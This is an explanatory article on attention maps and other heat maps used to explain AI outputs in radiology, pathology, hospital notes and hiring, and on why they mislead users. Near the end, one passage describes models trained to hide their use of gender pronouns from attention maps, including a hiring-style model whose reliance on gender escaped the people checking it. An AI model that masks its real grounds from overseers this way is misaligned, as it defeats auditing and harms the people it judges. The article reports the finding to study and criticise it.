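# Attention maps as explanations in medicine, law and hiring, and how they mislead users

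## What an attention map is and where people meet one

Attention maps and other heat maps are coloured overlays, or highlighted words, that an AI tool shows next to its answer to mark the parts of the input that mattered. On a chest X-ray, for example, a red patch might cover the lower part of one lung, with the word "pneumonia" and a probability beside the image. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known early program that takes a chest X-ray and returns the probability of pneumonia and a heat map of the areas "most indicative" of it. Clinics that use AI on chest X-rays already treat such maps as a quality check, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Other tools highlight words in a hospital note, passages in a court case or lines in a job application. The doctor, lawyer or recruiter then has to decide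 how far to trust the answer and the highlighting that supposedly explains it.

### From a weight to a colour

A model, here, is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers learned from examples. Nobody wrote rules telling CheXNet what an infected lung looks like, as they would for an ordinary program. Its makers trained it on close to 100,000 chest X-rays, with disease labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Training adjusted the numbers until the model's outputs fitted the labels. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet to see how well it would work in other hospitals, and counted 6,963,081 such numbers in their version. Nobody can work out what the model has learned by reading seven million numbers, which is a large part of why people want a heat map.

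A prediction is the model's output for a new case, usually a label with a probability. The term does not imply a forecast, since a model can predict whether a patient already has pneumonia.

Many models contain a step called attention, which uses a weighted sum to combine many pieces of information into one. The pieces might be the squares of an image or the words of a sentence. Each piece gets an attention weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. A piece with a weight of 0.4 contributes a lot to the sum, while one with a weight of 0.001 contributes almost nothing. The weights are multipliers that the model computes anew for every input, although the name "attention" suggests eyes moving over a page.

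A program draws an attention map by colouring each piece of the input according to its weight. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) uses models that cut a medical image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 squares and add one extra slot that gathers information for the final decision. The attention map consists of the weights that this slot assigns to the squares in the model's last layer. Enlarging the grid to the size of the X-ray, smoothing the edges and colouring the large weights red can produce a red patch on the lung. With text, the program shades each word according to its weight. With a patient record, it can shade each entry, such as a diagnosis code or a prescription.

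The colours show relative weight. If a model spread its attention evenly, each of the 196 squares would get a weight of about 0.005, and each word of a 2,000-word hospital summary about 0.0005. Drawing programs commonly stretch the colour scale to make such small weights visible. Red then marks an area with more weight than the rest of the image, so a model with nearly equal weights can still produce a vivid patch.

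### Heat maps with no attention in them

CheXNet's red patch is a class activation map, not an attention map. It combines the image features in the model's last layers, weighting each by how much it adds to the pneumonia score. Grad-CAM, a close relative introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), is one of the most common heat maps in radiology. It needs no attention step and instead uses gradients, which measure how the score for one class changes when the model's internal features change.

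A model multiplies by its attention weights while computing its answer. Grad-CAM produces its map afterwards, for one chosen label. If the user switches the label from pneumonia to fluid around the lung, the area Grad-CAM highlights may move, but a standard attention map stays the same because the model used one set of weights for all the labels.

People often use "attention map" for other kinds of heatmap too. *Explainable transfer learning ensemble AI model for lung ultrasound pneumothorax detection* averages the maps of five models, all made with a Grad-CAM variant, and calls the result an "attention map". *Computer-aided diagnostic for classifying chest X-ray images using deep ensemble learning* describes its Grad-CAM colours as the places where the models "pay more attention". Users and vendors often talk the same way, understandably, since both kinds of map appear on screen as a red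 patch. Radiologists also say "saliency map", which covers all of these displays. The confusion matters because most studies of how people use these displays tested Grad-CAM, boxes or word highlights, and their results apply to attention maps only by analogy.

### What a red patch may mean

A doctor can take the highlighted patch to mean that the pneumonia is there, that the model based its answer on that part of the image, or that the patch shows why the answer is right. People shift between these readings without noticing, yet any of them can be true while the others are false.

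A heat map may be accurate about the model and still be useless for finding the disease. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post by one of the researchers who rebuilt CheXNet, shows an X-ray to which a model gave a 5% probability of pneumonia. That was high for the dataset, where the average was 1.2% and the image ranked at the 97.5th percentile. The signs of infection were in the lower half of the right lung, but the heat map (made from the model's internal activations, with no attention weights) showed two of the most suspicious parts of that lung counting against pneumonia. The lower edge of the picture raised the score most. In another X-ray, the score was raised by the printed word PORTABLE and the markers that technicians use to tell left from right. Portable machines are used for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so the label helps predict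 who is likely to have pneumonia even though it is not a sign of infection.

Cues like these can help a model a lot. In Zech and colleagues' data, 34.2% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, against 1.2% from another. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone, without using the images, scored 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The full model, trained on data from both systems, scored 0.931 there but 0.815 at a third system not used in training.

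The opposite mismatch is harder to spot. A display that coloured any pale, cloudy area of lung, whatever the model had computed, would mark the infection in most pneumonia cases. A radiologist would agree with it, even if the model's score had come from a marker in the corner of the image. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists, calls this the more worrying mismatch because nobody can tell such a map by eye from one that reflects the model's computation.

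Even if the patch sits on the cloudy area and the model did use that area, the answer can still be wrong. A patchy white region in a lung may come from pneumonia or from many other things, and Zech and colleagues note that X-ray findings are necessary but not sufficient for the diagnosis, since the patient must also have symptoms. Experts also disagree about these images. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored four radiologists and CheXNet, each against the labels of the other four readers, the radiologists averaged 0.387 on a measure with a maximum of 1, and the model scored 0.435.

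In *Cognitive Differences in Human and AI Explanation*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2022) listened to 13 radiologists and trainees explaining X-rays of possible COVID-19 patients. In a typical explanation, the speaker points to a region, names what is there (such as a "ground glass opacity", a hazy area), and reasons from that to a likely infection. The speaker also hedges, mentions other possible diagnoses, and perhaps orders another scan. A heat map only marks a region. The group was small, and the participants were speaking to imagined colleagues over video, but the difference between marking a region and giving reasons does not depend on the sample size. A radiologist's reasons may also not match what the heat map highlights. They could fully justify the word "pneumonia" on an X-ray where the model's patch sat on the PORTABLE label.

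### Where the habit came from

Attention was developed to improve translation software. Earlier neural translation programs compressed each sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers and translated from that, which worked badly for long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, let the program look back at the source sentence for every word it produced, giving the source words new weights each time. This raised its English-to-French score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

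Bahdanau and colleagues drew the weights as a grid, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and lighter squares for larger weights. For "European Economic Area" the light squares correctly ran in reverse order, because French puts the noun first ("zone économique européenne"). They wrote that such a grid shows which source words the program "considered more important". Their evidence was thin, since they showed only four sample sentences and their test was whether the alignments "agree well with our intuition".

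A year later, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) applied the same idea to pictures in *Show, Attend and Tell*. Their program wrote captions, and for each word they enlarged a 14-by-14 grid of weights and laid it over the photograph. They presented this as a way to visualise what the model "sees". They also went further than the translation researchers by using the overlays to get an idea of why the program had made mistakes, such as a caption about a woman holding a clock. A doctor or a recruiter would want to use the display in the same way.

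By 2016 researchers were making a stronger claim, that "attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace (2019) quoted that line in *Attention is not Explanation* and argued against it, though one of them had made a similar claim in earlier work. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) then disputed that paper's argument. Neither paper ended the practice of treating attention weights as explanations. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) still describes the weights as a direct indication of what is most important to a model, but also advises researchers to be "extremely careful" about drawing conclusions from them.

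### Looking right and being accurate

Agreement with intuition is now called *plausibility*. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how convincing an explanation is to people, and separates it from *faithfulness*, how accurately the explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction. Plausibility depends on the viewer as much as on the map. Of the three readings of the red patch, faithfulness concerns only what the model used. *Localisation* concerns whether the patch overlaps the region an expert would mark.

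Asking experts whether a heat map looks right cannot show that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Clinicians gave the Grad-CAM maps in *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray system, a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5, which shows that the maps highlighted the areas a doctor would expect. All 100 maps in that review came from cases the model had got right, so the score doesn't measure how the maps look when the model is wrong.

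An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text tool that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this tool because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but every highlight would be a false account of what the model used. Their worst case is a judge who reads a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, sees a convincing explanation, and wrongly takes it for the model's reasoning. Researchers have no settled way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, calls this an open problem because different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

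The judge's mistake is a form of *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. A common cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking it oneself. A person can have this bias for months without making a mistake if the AI's outputs happen to be right.

### Why show the map at all

There is a good case for showing users the attention map, because a user who sees what the model used can apply knowledge the model lacks and catch its errors. A test score is the model's average over past patients, which does not help a doctor much in deciding whether the model is right about this one. Models also learn shortcuts that no doctor would accept. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* mentions models for collapsed lung that rely on the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to *treat* a collapsed lung. In an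 emergency department, such a model could miss the patients who have not been treated yet. A doctor who sees a red patch on the drain can recognize the tube and set the answer aside at a glance, without any mathematics or access to the seven million numbers.

Some evidence supports this. The PORTABLE label came to light when a researcher with medical training noticed colour on heat maps where no disease could be. *Grad-CAM* reports that its maps helped untrained people tell a stronger model from a weaker one. The radiology review says explanations should help clinicians avoid both blind trust and reflexive dismissal.

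The argument holds only if the map is faithful, the user looks at it and can recognise bad grounds on sight, and the model's error comes from bad grounds. If a model mistakes fluid for infection and the patch lies over the fluid, the doctor sees nothing odd. A model can also be right on bad grounds. In the X-ray with the 5% probability, the lung did show signs of pneumonia, and the model had ranked the image as suspicious for reasons related to the picture's frame. A doctor who dismissed the warning because the colour was in the wrong place would have dismissed a correct warning.

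## How an attention map is made from a model's weights

A vision transformer, an image model built mostly from attention steps, computes several million attention weights for a single X-ray, but the attention map on the screen shows only 196 numbers. Whoever builds the display has to choose a method for reducing the weights to those 196 numbers, and the common methods can put the red area in different places. The software then enlarges, rescales and colours the result, which can change the picture just as much.

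### From an image to a table of weights

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image with 16-by-16-pixel patches gives (224 × 224) / (16 × 16) = 196 patches. Medical images are usually larger, so the software shrinks them first. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, shrank breast ultrasound images from 500 by 500 pixels to 224 by 224.

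The model turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. Each item in the resulting sequence is called a token. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model also puts a summary token at the front, which belongs to no patch and gathers information for the final decision. An X-ray becomes 197 tokens, and only the summary token's final state goes on to the part of the model that picks the label.

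In each layer the model updates every token by mixing in information from the others. For each token it computes three new lists of numbers, a query (q), a key (k) and a value (v). How much token i takes from token j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / [the sum of exp(score(i, m)) over all tokens m]

Here d is the length of the query and key lists. The second line is the softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

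The softmax makes a token's attention weights add up to 1, even if nothing in the image is useful. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. A large weight therefore means that one token scored higher than the others, not that the match was strong.

To compute token i's new content, the model multiplies each token's value list by its weight and adds the results. An attention map shows the weights but not the values, which is one reason to doubt that it shows which tokens mattered to the output.

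Each layer does all this in several parallel copies, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so for each image it produces 144 tables of 197 by 197 weights, or about 5.6 million numbers.

### The last-layer map

The simplest method, which produced Chung and colleagues' maps, uses only the last layer. The program takes the summary token's row from each of the 12 tables, averages the 12 rows, and drops the weight the summary token gives to itself, leaving 196 numbers.

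Averaging hides differences between heads. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, coloured the heads of a model's last layer separately and found that they marked different objects or parts of objects, some as small as a flag. When they compared two models, they showed the best head of each. This is reasonable for showing what a model can do, but a hospital's software has no way to identify the best head for a new patient.

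Dropping the summary token's own weight also hides how much weight the patches received in total. Once the program rescales the remaining 196 numbers, the map looks the same whether the patches received 90% of the weight or 10%. Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, found that in one family of models the summary token gives most of its weight to itself.

By the last layer, a patch's token also contains information from elsewhere in the image, because earlier layers have mixed it in. The last-layer map still puts the colour on the original square.

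### Rollout, and an example with two patches

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. A transformer layer adds its output to its input and does not simply replace it, an arrangement known as a skip connection (or residual connection). If V is the table of token contents and W the table of attention weights, the new contents are roughly V + WV. Abnar and Zuidema account for this by mixing W half and half with I, the table in which every token gives all its weight to itself:

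A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

The program averages the heads in each layer, builds A for each layer, and multiplies the tables together, with the last layer on the left. The summary token's row in the product is the map. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used this method for the maps in their paper.

A small model with two layers, a summary token C and two patches, P1 and P2, illustrates the difference. In layer 2, C gives P1 a weight of 0.9 and P2 a weight of 0.1. In layer 1, C attends only to itself, and each patch gives itself a weight of 0.2 and the other patch 0.8.

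The last-layer map reads 90/10 in favour of P1. But by then P1's token has taken in a good deal of P2, since layer 1 gave P2 four times the weight that P1 kept for itself. For rollout, the program first mixes in the skip connections. C's row in layer 2 becomes 0.5 for C, 0.45 for P1 and 0.05 for P2. In layer 1, P1's row becomes 0.6 for itself and 0.4 for P2, and P2's row becomes 0.6 for itself and 0.4 for P1. Multiplying along each route and adding up gives:

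P1: 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.29

P2: 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.21

The other 0.50 stays with C. If we exclude that share and rescale the rest to 100%, rollout gives a 58/42 split, with P1 still slightly ahead.

The half-and-half mix is an assumption. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) writes the recipe with an adjustable share for attention, where a share of one half gives rollout and a share of 1 ignores the skip connection. With a share of 1, the example comes out at 26/74 and P2 gets the red patch. P2 takes the lead once the share passes 0.625, even though the model and the image are the same.

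Abnar and Zuidema describe a second method, attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could pass from each patch to C. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, P1 could send 0.50 and P2 0.45.

| Recipe | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 90% | 10% |
| Attention rollout | 58% | 42% |
| Attention flow | 53% | 47% |
| Layers multiplied without skip connections | 26% | 74% |

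Some evidence suggests that tracing attention back through the layers, as rollout does, helps. In a small model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, Abnar and Zuidema blanked out one word at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. Those changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's weights and 0.71 with rollout. Abnar and Zuidema still warned that rollout makes "many simplifying assumptions". Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, object to two of them, the equal weighting of heads and the fixed share for the skip connection. A layer can leave some tokens almost untouched and change others heavily, so their method estimates the share for each layer and each image.

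### Maps made for one label

The last-layer map and rollout come out the same for every label. Gradient-weighted recipes change that. The program computes how the score for one label would respond to a small change in each attention weight, multiplies each weight by that gradient, and sets negative results to zero. It then averages the heads and multiplies the layers together as in rollout:

A = I + average over heads of [gradient × W], negatives set to zero

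Suppose that, in the two-patch example, a larger weight from C to P1 would lower the pneumonia score. The gradient there is negative, so the 0.9 becomes zero and any colour layer 2 adds comes from P2's 0.1. Barekatain and Glocker used a method of this kind, called gradient attention rollout. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, use a more elaborate method that replaces the raw weight with a relevance score, which the program passes back from the output through every layer, including those without attention.

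Grad-CAM's makers designed it for convolutional networks, an older type of image model that produces a stack of feature maps. Each feature map is a coarse grid recording where the model detected some pattern. If F₁, F₂ and so on are the feature maps and y is the score for the chosen label, the recipe in *Grad-CAM* is:

importance of map k = average of ∂y/∂Fₖ over all squares of the grid

heat map = ReLU(the sum of importance × Fₖ over all maps k)

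ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If two features both have the value 2 in a square, and their importances are 0.5 and −0.3, the square gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 and some colour. A square that contains only the second feature, again with the value 2, gets −0.6, which becomes zero, so evidence against the label looks the same as no evidence. A radiologist cannot tell from a Grad-CAM map that part of a lung counted *against* pneumonia.

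People apply Grad-CAM to transformers in different ways. Barekatain and Glocker apply it to the internal features of a chosen layer. Chefer and colleagues applied it to the summary token's attention weights from the last layer, because that was the best way they found to make it work. So a map labelled "Grad-CAM" may be made partly from attention weights.

### Pathology slides and hospital notes

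A digital pathology slide can have billions of pixels, far too many for a model to process in one go. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, cut tissue images into tiles, turn each tile into a list of numbers h, and combine the lists with one attention step:

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

The model predicts cancer or no cancer from z. The weights come from a softmax over the tiles, as before, but a small network scores each tile directly, without queries and keys. The breast cancer images yielded up to 672 tiles each. With 672 tiles, equal weights would be about 0.0015. *Active Learning Enhances Classification of Histopathology Whole Slide Images* (2023) uses the same formula on whole slides.

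This kind of map avoids the mixing problem because the model processes each tile separately until the final sum, so each weight belongs to one tile. In a colon cancer example, the tiles with large weights largely matched the cells that experts had marked, even though the training labels covered only whole images. Ilse and colleagues caution that the weights are only a proxy for a score on each tile. A tile can get a large weight because its healthy appearance is informative.

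Software that assigns diagnosis or billing codes to hospital notes often goes a step further and learns a separate query for every code. If uᶜ is the query for code c and hₙ holds the content around word n, then:

weight of word n for code c = softmax over all words of (uᶜ · hₙ)

The same note can then be highlighted differently for each code. The name of a heart drug might get a lot of weight for heart failure and almost none for a broken wrist. Each code's weights add up to 1 however unlikely the code is, so the software could highlight words as if a diagnosis were likely when the model gives it a 1% probability.

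### From 196 numbers to a smooth red patch

After any of these methods, the program arranges the numbers in their original grid, 14 by 14 for a 224-pixel image, and enlarges it to the size of the picture. It usually does this by bilinear interpolation, which makes each pixel a blend of the four nearest grid values. This turns 196 numbers into 50,176 coloured pixels, and the enlargement creates every gradual colour change between the original values. On a chest film 35 centimetres wide, each patch is 2.5 centimetres wide. A nodule one centimetre across can lie well inside a single patch, so the curved edge of a red blob cannot show the nodule's outline.

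Smaller patches give a finer grid but slow the model down. Caron and colleagues' small model processed 1,007 images a second with 16-pixel patches, but only 180 a second with 8-pixel patches, which give 784 values per image. The method of enlarging the map also affects results. When *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) repeated a comparison of explanation methods with linear instead of bilinear enlarging, the effect was half as large.

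Then comes the rescaling, which probably misleads people more than any other step. Most drawing programs need numbers between 0 and 1, and a common way to get them is min–max rescaling:

new value = (weight − smallest weight) / (largest weight − smallest weight)

Ilse and colleagues apply min–max rescaling to each image separately. Suppose a model spreads its attention almost evenly over an X-ray, with all 196 weights between 0.0050 and 0.0052, where an even share is 0.0051. The patch with 0.0052 becomes 1 and turns full red, and the patch with 0.0050 becomes 0 and turns blue. If one patch in another patient's X-ray has a weight of 0.2 and the others have weights close to 0, that patch also becomes 1 and turns the same red. In the two-patch example, rescaling turns 90/10, 58/42 and 53/47 into the same picture, with P1 at 1 and P2 at 0.

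Some models do have nearly even weights. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues measured the evenness of the summary token's weights by their entropy, which for 196 patches can be at most about 5.27. In models that had learned by filling in missing parts of pictures, the entropy was close to that limit. Training these models further to classify images lowered it considerably, so the weights in a finished medical product may well be less even. But Abnar and Zuidema's finished model, which was right 96% of the time, also had almost uniform weights above its third layer.

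Other ways of rescaling give different pictures. Dividing by the largest weight, without subtracting the smallest, would leave every patch of the nearly even X-ray at 0.96 or above, and the whole image would turn red. The doctor could then at least see that no patch stood out. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) compares such choices for heat maps and notes that the range of values differs considerably from image to image. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) uses a rule for gradient heat maps that ignores plus and minus signs, so evidence for and against a label gets the same colour. The rule also caps the top 1% of values, which stops a few extreme pixels from setting the scale and makes the other pixels look brighter.

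### Thresholds, colours, layers and heads

Some displays show only the patches above a cut-off, or draw a box around them, but there is no standard cut-off. *Grad-CAM* keeps everything above 15% of the maximum and draws a box around the largest connected piece. Caron and colleagues keep the largest weights until they add up to 60% of the total. Chefer and colleagues use the mean as the cut-off, and *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) uses the mean plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

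If five patches have weights of 0.40, 0.24, 0.21, 0.10 and 0.05, the 15% rule marks four of them, the mean marks three, the 60% rule marks two, and the mean plus one standard deviation marks one. Depending on the rule, a radiologist would see anything from a small spot to most of the picture marked.

Many programs colour the map with a scale called "jet", which runs from blue through green and yellow to red. The sample code in *Salient ImageNet* (2021) rescales the map to between 0 and 1, enlarges it, converts it to jet colours, adds it to the photograph and divides the sum by its maximum. Even the lowest value is coloured blue, so no area is left blank to show where the map highlights nothing. Adding the two pictures and scaling them back down can also reduce the original's contrast by up to half, which is a drawback if the original is an X-ray that somebody still has to read.

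Models that read text often split long medical words into pieces, so the program that draws the map has to shade each word by the sum, the average or the largest of its pieces' weights. Some models also limit the length of their input, to 512 tokens in the one Chefer and colleagues used. A longer hospital summary has to go through in sections. The weights in each section add up to 1 separately, so the darkest word on page one may have a very different weight from the darkest word on page three.

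The choice of layer matters a lot for images. When Chefer and colleagues built their map from the single layer nearest the output, it separated object from background correctly for 78.3% of pixels in ordinary photographs, compared with 60.3% for a layer near the input. Maps of three-dimensional scans also depend on how much weight each slice is given. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applied seven mapping methods to one breast MRI model. The maps of a cancer mostly agreed on where the lesion was, but the maps of a breast with no lesion differed from method to method.

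### What the user is not told

A doctor can't tell from the finished picture which of these choices were made. A red patch looks the same whether it came from the last layer, rollout or Grad-CAM, whether the program averaged twelve heads or showed one, and whether the scale was fixed for all patients or set by this image alone. The doctor also can't recover the original weights from the colours, because the rescaled map no longer records the smallest and largest values.

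A one-line caption would fix most of this. It might read "summary-token weights, last layer, average of 12 heads, scale set by this image, highest weight 0.0052, even share 0.0051". A doctor who read that caption under a vivid red patch would have good reason to ignore the patch, because its weight is barely above an even share.

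## Why a large attention weight need not be a reason

If the caption gave the raw numbers, a doctor could check whether a red patch has a large weight or only looks as if it does. Suppose one patch out of 196 does get a weight of 0.7, more than a hundred times an even share. That patch may still have had little effect on the answer, or may even have pushed the model towards the opposite one, though most people would take it for the model's reason.

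### A bright patch that counts against the diagnosis

The problem is easiest to see in the slide models that Ilse and colleagues introduced, because they have only one attention step. In the simplest version, the model multiplies the weighted sum of the patches (lists h, weights a) by one more learned list, w, to get a score for the disease. For a slide with three patches, the sum can be rearranged:

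score = w · (a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + a₃h₃) = a₁(w · h₁) + a₂(w · h₂) + a₃(w · h₃)

Each bracket is the score the model would give to a slide made of that patch alone. A positive score counts for the disease and a negative one against it. What a patch adds to the result is its weight times its score:

| Patch | Weight | Score for the disease | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.2 | +4 | +0.80 |
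| 3 | 0.1 | +1 | +0.10 |

The contributions add up to a score of +0.55, which the usual formula, 1 / (1 + e^−score), turns into a probability of 63%. The attention map shows patch 1 in red, although it is the only patch that counts against the disease. Patch 2 supplies nearly all the evidence, but it appears blue because min–max rescaling gives it 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. A pathologist might see healthy tissue in the red patch and overrule the model, without knowing that the model had also scored that patch as healthy.

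Training does not ensure that a large attention weight marks a reason for the prediction. As *GCE-MIL* (2026) points out, training adjusts the weights only to get the slide's label right, and developers then reuse them as evidence, a purpose they were not trained for. *Beyond attention* (Bonnaffé, Hamdy and colleagues, 2023) makes the same criticism of prostate cancer models, whose maps do not show whether a bright region counts for or against the label.

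Many slide models also apply a nonlinear step, such as ReLU, between the sum and the score. The score then no longer splits into separate contributions from each patch, and a patch with a small weight can still strongly affect the score, as *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) notes.

The last-layer map and rollout are also the same for every label, which makes the sign problem worse. Suppose the same model checks the three patches for a second disease and scores them +3, −1 and 0. The contributions are now +2.10, −0.20 and 0, and the probability is 87%. Patch 1 is the main reason for the second diagnosis and the main reason against the first, but the pathologist sees the same red patch beside both.

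### What the weight multiplies

In a transformer, each weight multiplies a value list, and some value lists contain much larger numbers than others. The usual measure of a list's size is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example. A weight of 0.1 on a list with a norm of 20 produces a list with a norm of 2.0, twice as large as a weight of 1.0 produces from a list with a norm of 1. An attention map would show the token with the 0.1 weight as almost irrelevant.

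*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) used 992 Wikipedia passages to compare each attention weight in BERT, a widely used text model with 12 layers of 12 heads, with the norm (size) of the list of numbers it multiplies. Within a typical head the norms varied by about 22% around their average, so for most words the weight is a rough guide to how much the word adds in that layer. But rare words had larger norms than common ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and norm), while rarity was barely correlated with the weights (0.06). BERT reduces the contribution of words like "the" through their smaller norms, which a map of the weights cannot show.

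The large errors were in tokens that carry little meaning. BERT's input includes a marker that separates two passages, and this marker, along with full stops and commas, received very large weights. The marker's lists of numbers were small, and smaller where its weight was larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. This probably happens because a head with nothing useful to collect must still put its weight somewhere, and a token with a tiny list has little effect on the output. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret their result as support for this explanation. In a hospital note, the same effect could put dark shading on a comma. They tested only text, so their result does not show how often something similar happens in X-rays.

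Multiplying weight by norm accounts for a list's size but not its direction. Two lists of equal size can point in opposite directions and cancel out, and a large list can leave the disease score unchanged. In the slide example, the minus sign came from w · h, which depends on direction. Norms are never negative, so a map of them could not have shown that patch 1 counted against the diagnosis.

### Words that carry other words

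In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a word remains in its own token as the layers mix in information from other words. They ran 408 examples from a collection of paraphrases through BERT and used gradients to estimate how strongly each input word affected each token after every layer. A word's median share in its own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another word contributed more than the token's own word in 30% of tokens.

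The same experiment also partly supports the use of these maps. In the other 70% of tokens, the original word was still the largest single contributor, and a simple learned conversion could recover the right word from the last layer 93% of the time. Most of the mixing was between close neighbours. So a highlight on "effusion" may really concern "no effusion" or "small effusion", and missing the "no" in a hospital note would be a serious mistake. Shading whole phrases would probably mislead users less often than shading single words.

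Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, show how far the mixing can go. They trained models to guess a person's gender from a biography whose label depended entirely on its pronouns, with a penalty for putting attention weight on those pronouns. One of the models was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions, so that every word's list can carry traces of the others. Even after the researchers set the pronouns' weights to zero, it got more than 99% of the biographies right, because the neighbouring words had already taken in the information. A model with no mixing before its attention step fell to about 50%, which is guessing. That simpler model had kept its accuracy under the penalty in another way, by making the pronouns' lists much larger to offset the small weights. (Training with the same kind of penalty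 also hid a hiring-style model's use of gender from people who were checking for it.)

### Many sets of weights, one output

If three words have values of 2, 4 and 3, attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a weighted sum of 3, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. The rest of the model receives the same number either way, but one map highlights the first two words and the other highlights only the third.

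Brunner and colleagues proved that when a transformer's input is long enough, infinitely many sets of attention weights produce exactly the same output. Each head in BERT uses value vectors of 64 numbers. For each token, the head's weights must produce the 64 numbers of its output and add up to 1, which makes 65 conditions. If the input has more than 65 tokens, there are more weights than conditions. Vision transformers of the common size also use 64 numbers per head. An X-ray with 197 tokens has 197 weights in each row, which leaves at least 132 independent ways to shift weight without changing the head's output.

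A proposed remedy, "effective attention", subtracts the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak on the separator marker, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found using a different method. However, the corrected values can be negative and can no longer be read as shares of a whole, so they are harder to show in a simple heat map.

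The proof is limited because the model computes only one set of weights for a given input. A main point of dispute in 2019 was whether the other sets it could have used undermine that set as an explanation.

### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on text, mostly in BiLSTM models, with tasks ranging from sorting movie reviews to finding diabetes in hospital discharge summaries.

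To test the first expectation, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. Kendall's tau compares two rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. The average tau between attention and gradients was about 0.37 for long movie reviews, between 0.38 and 0.47 for the diabetes notes, and only 0.08 to 0.13 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple model that did not mix words before the attention step, the average rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the tasks with two possible answers, which fits the mixing problem well.

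"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether changing only a trained model's attention weights changes its output, as would be expected if the weights explained that output. The paper reports the median change in output after shuffling the weights among the words 100 times for each text. It also describes a search for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative movie review, the model's original weights highlighted "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights in that review typically changed the output by 0.006.

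The diabetes notes were an exception. When the model had found signs of diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search had trouble finding very different weights that gave nearly the same output. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that strongly indicate the disease. Attention maps may therefore be most trustworthy for notes with one or two decisive words, where a doctor needs the least help finding them.

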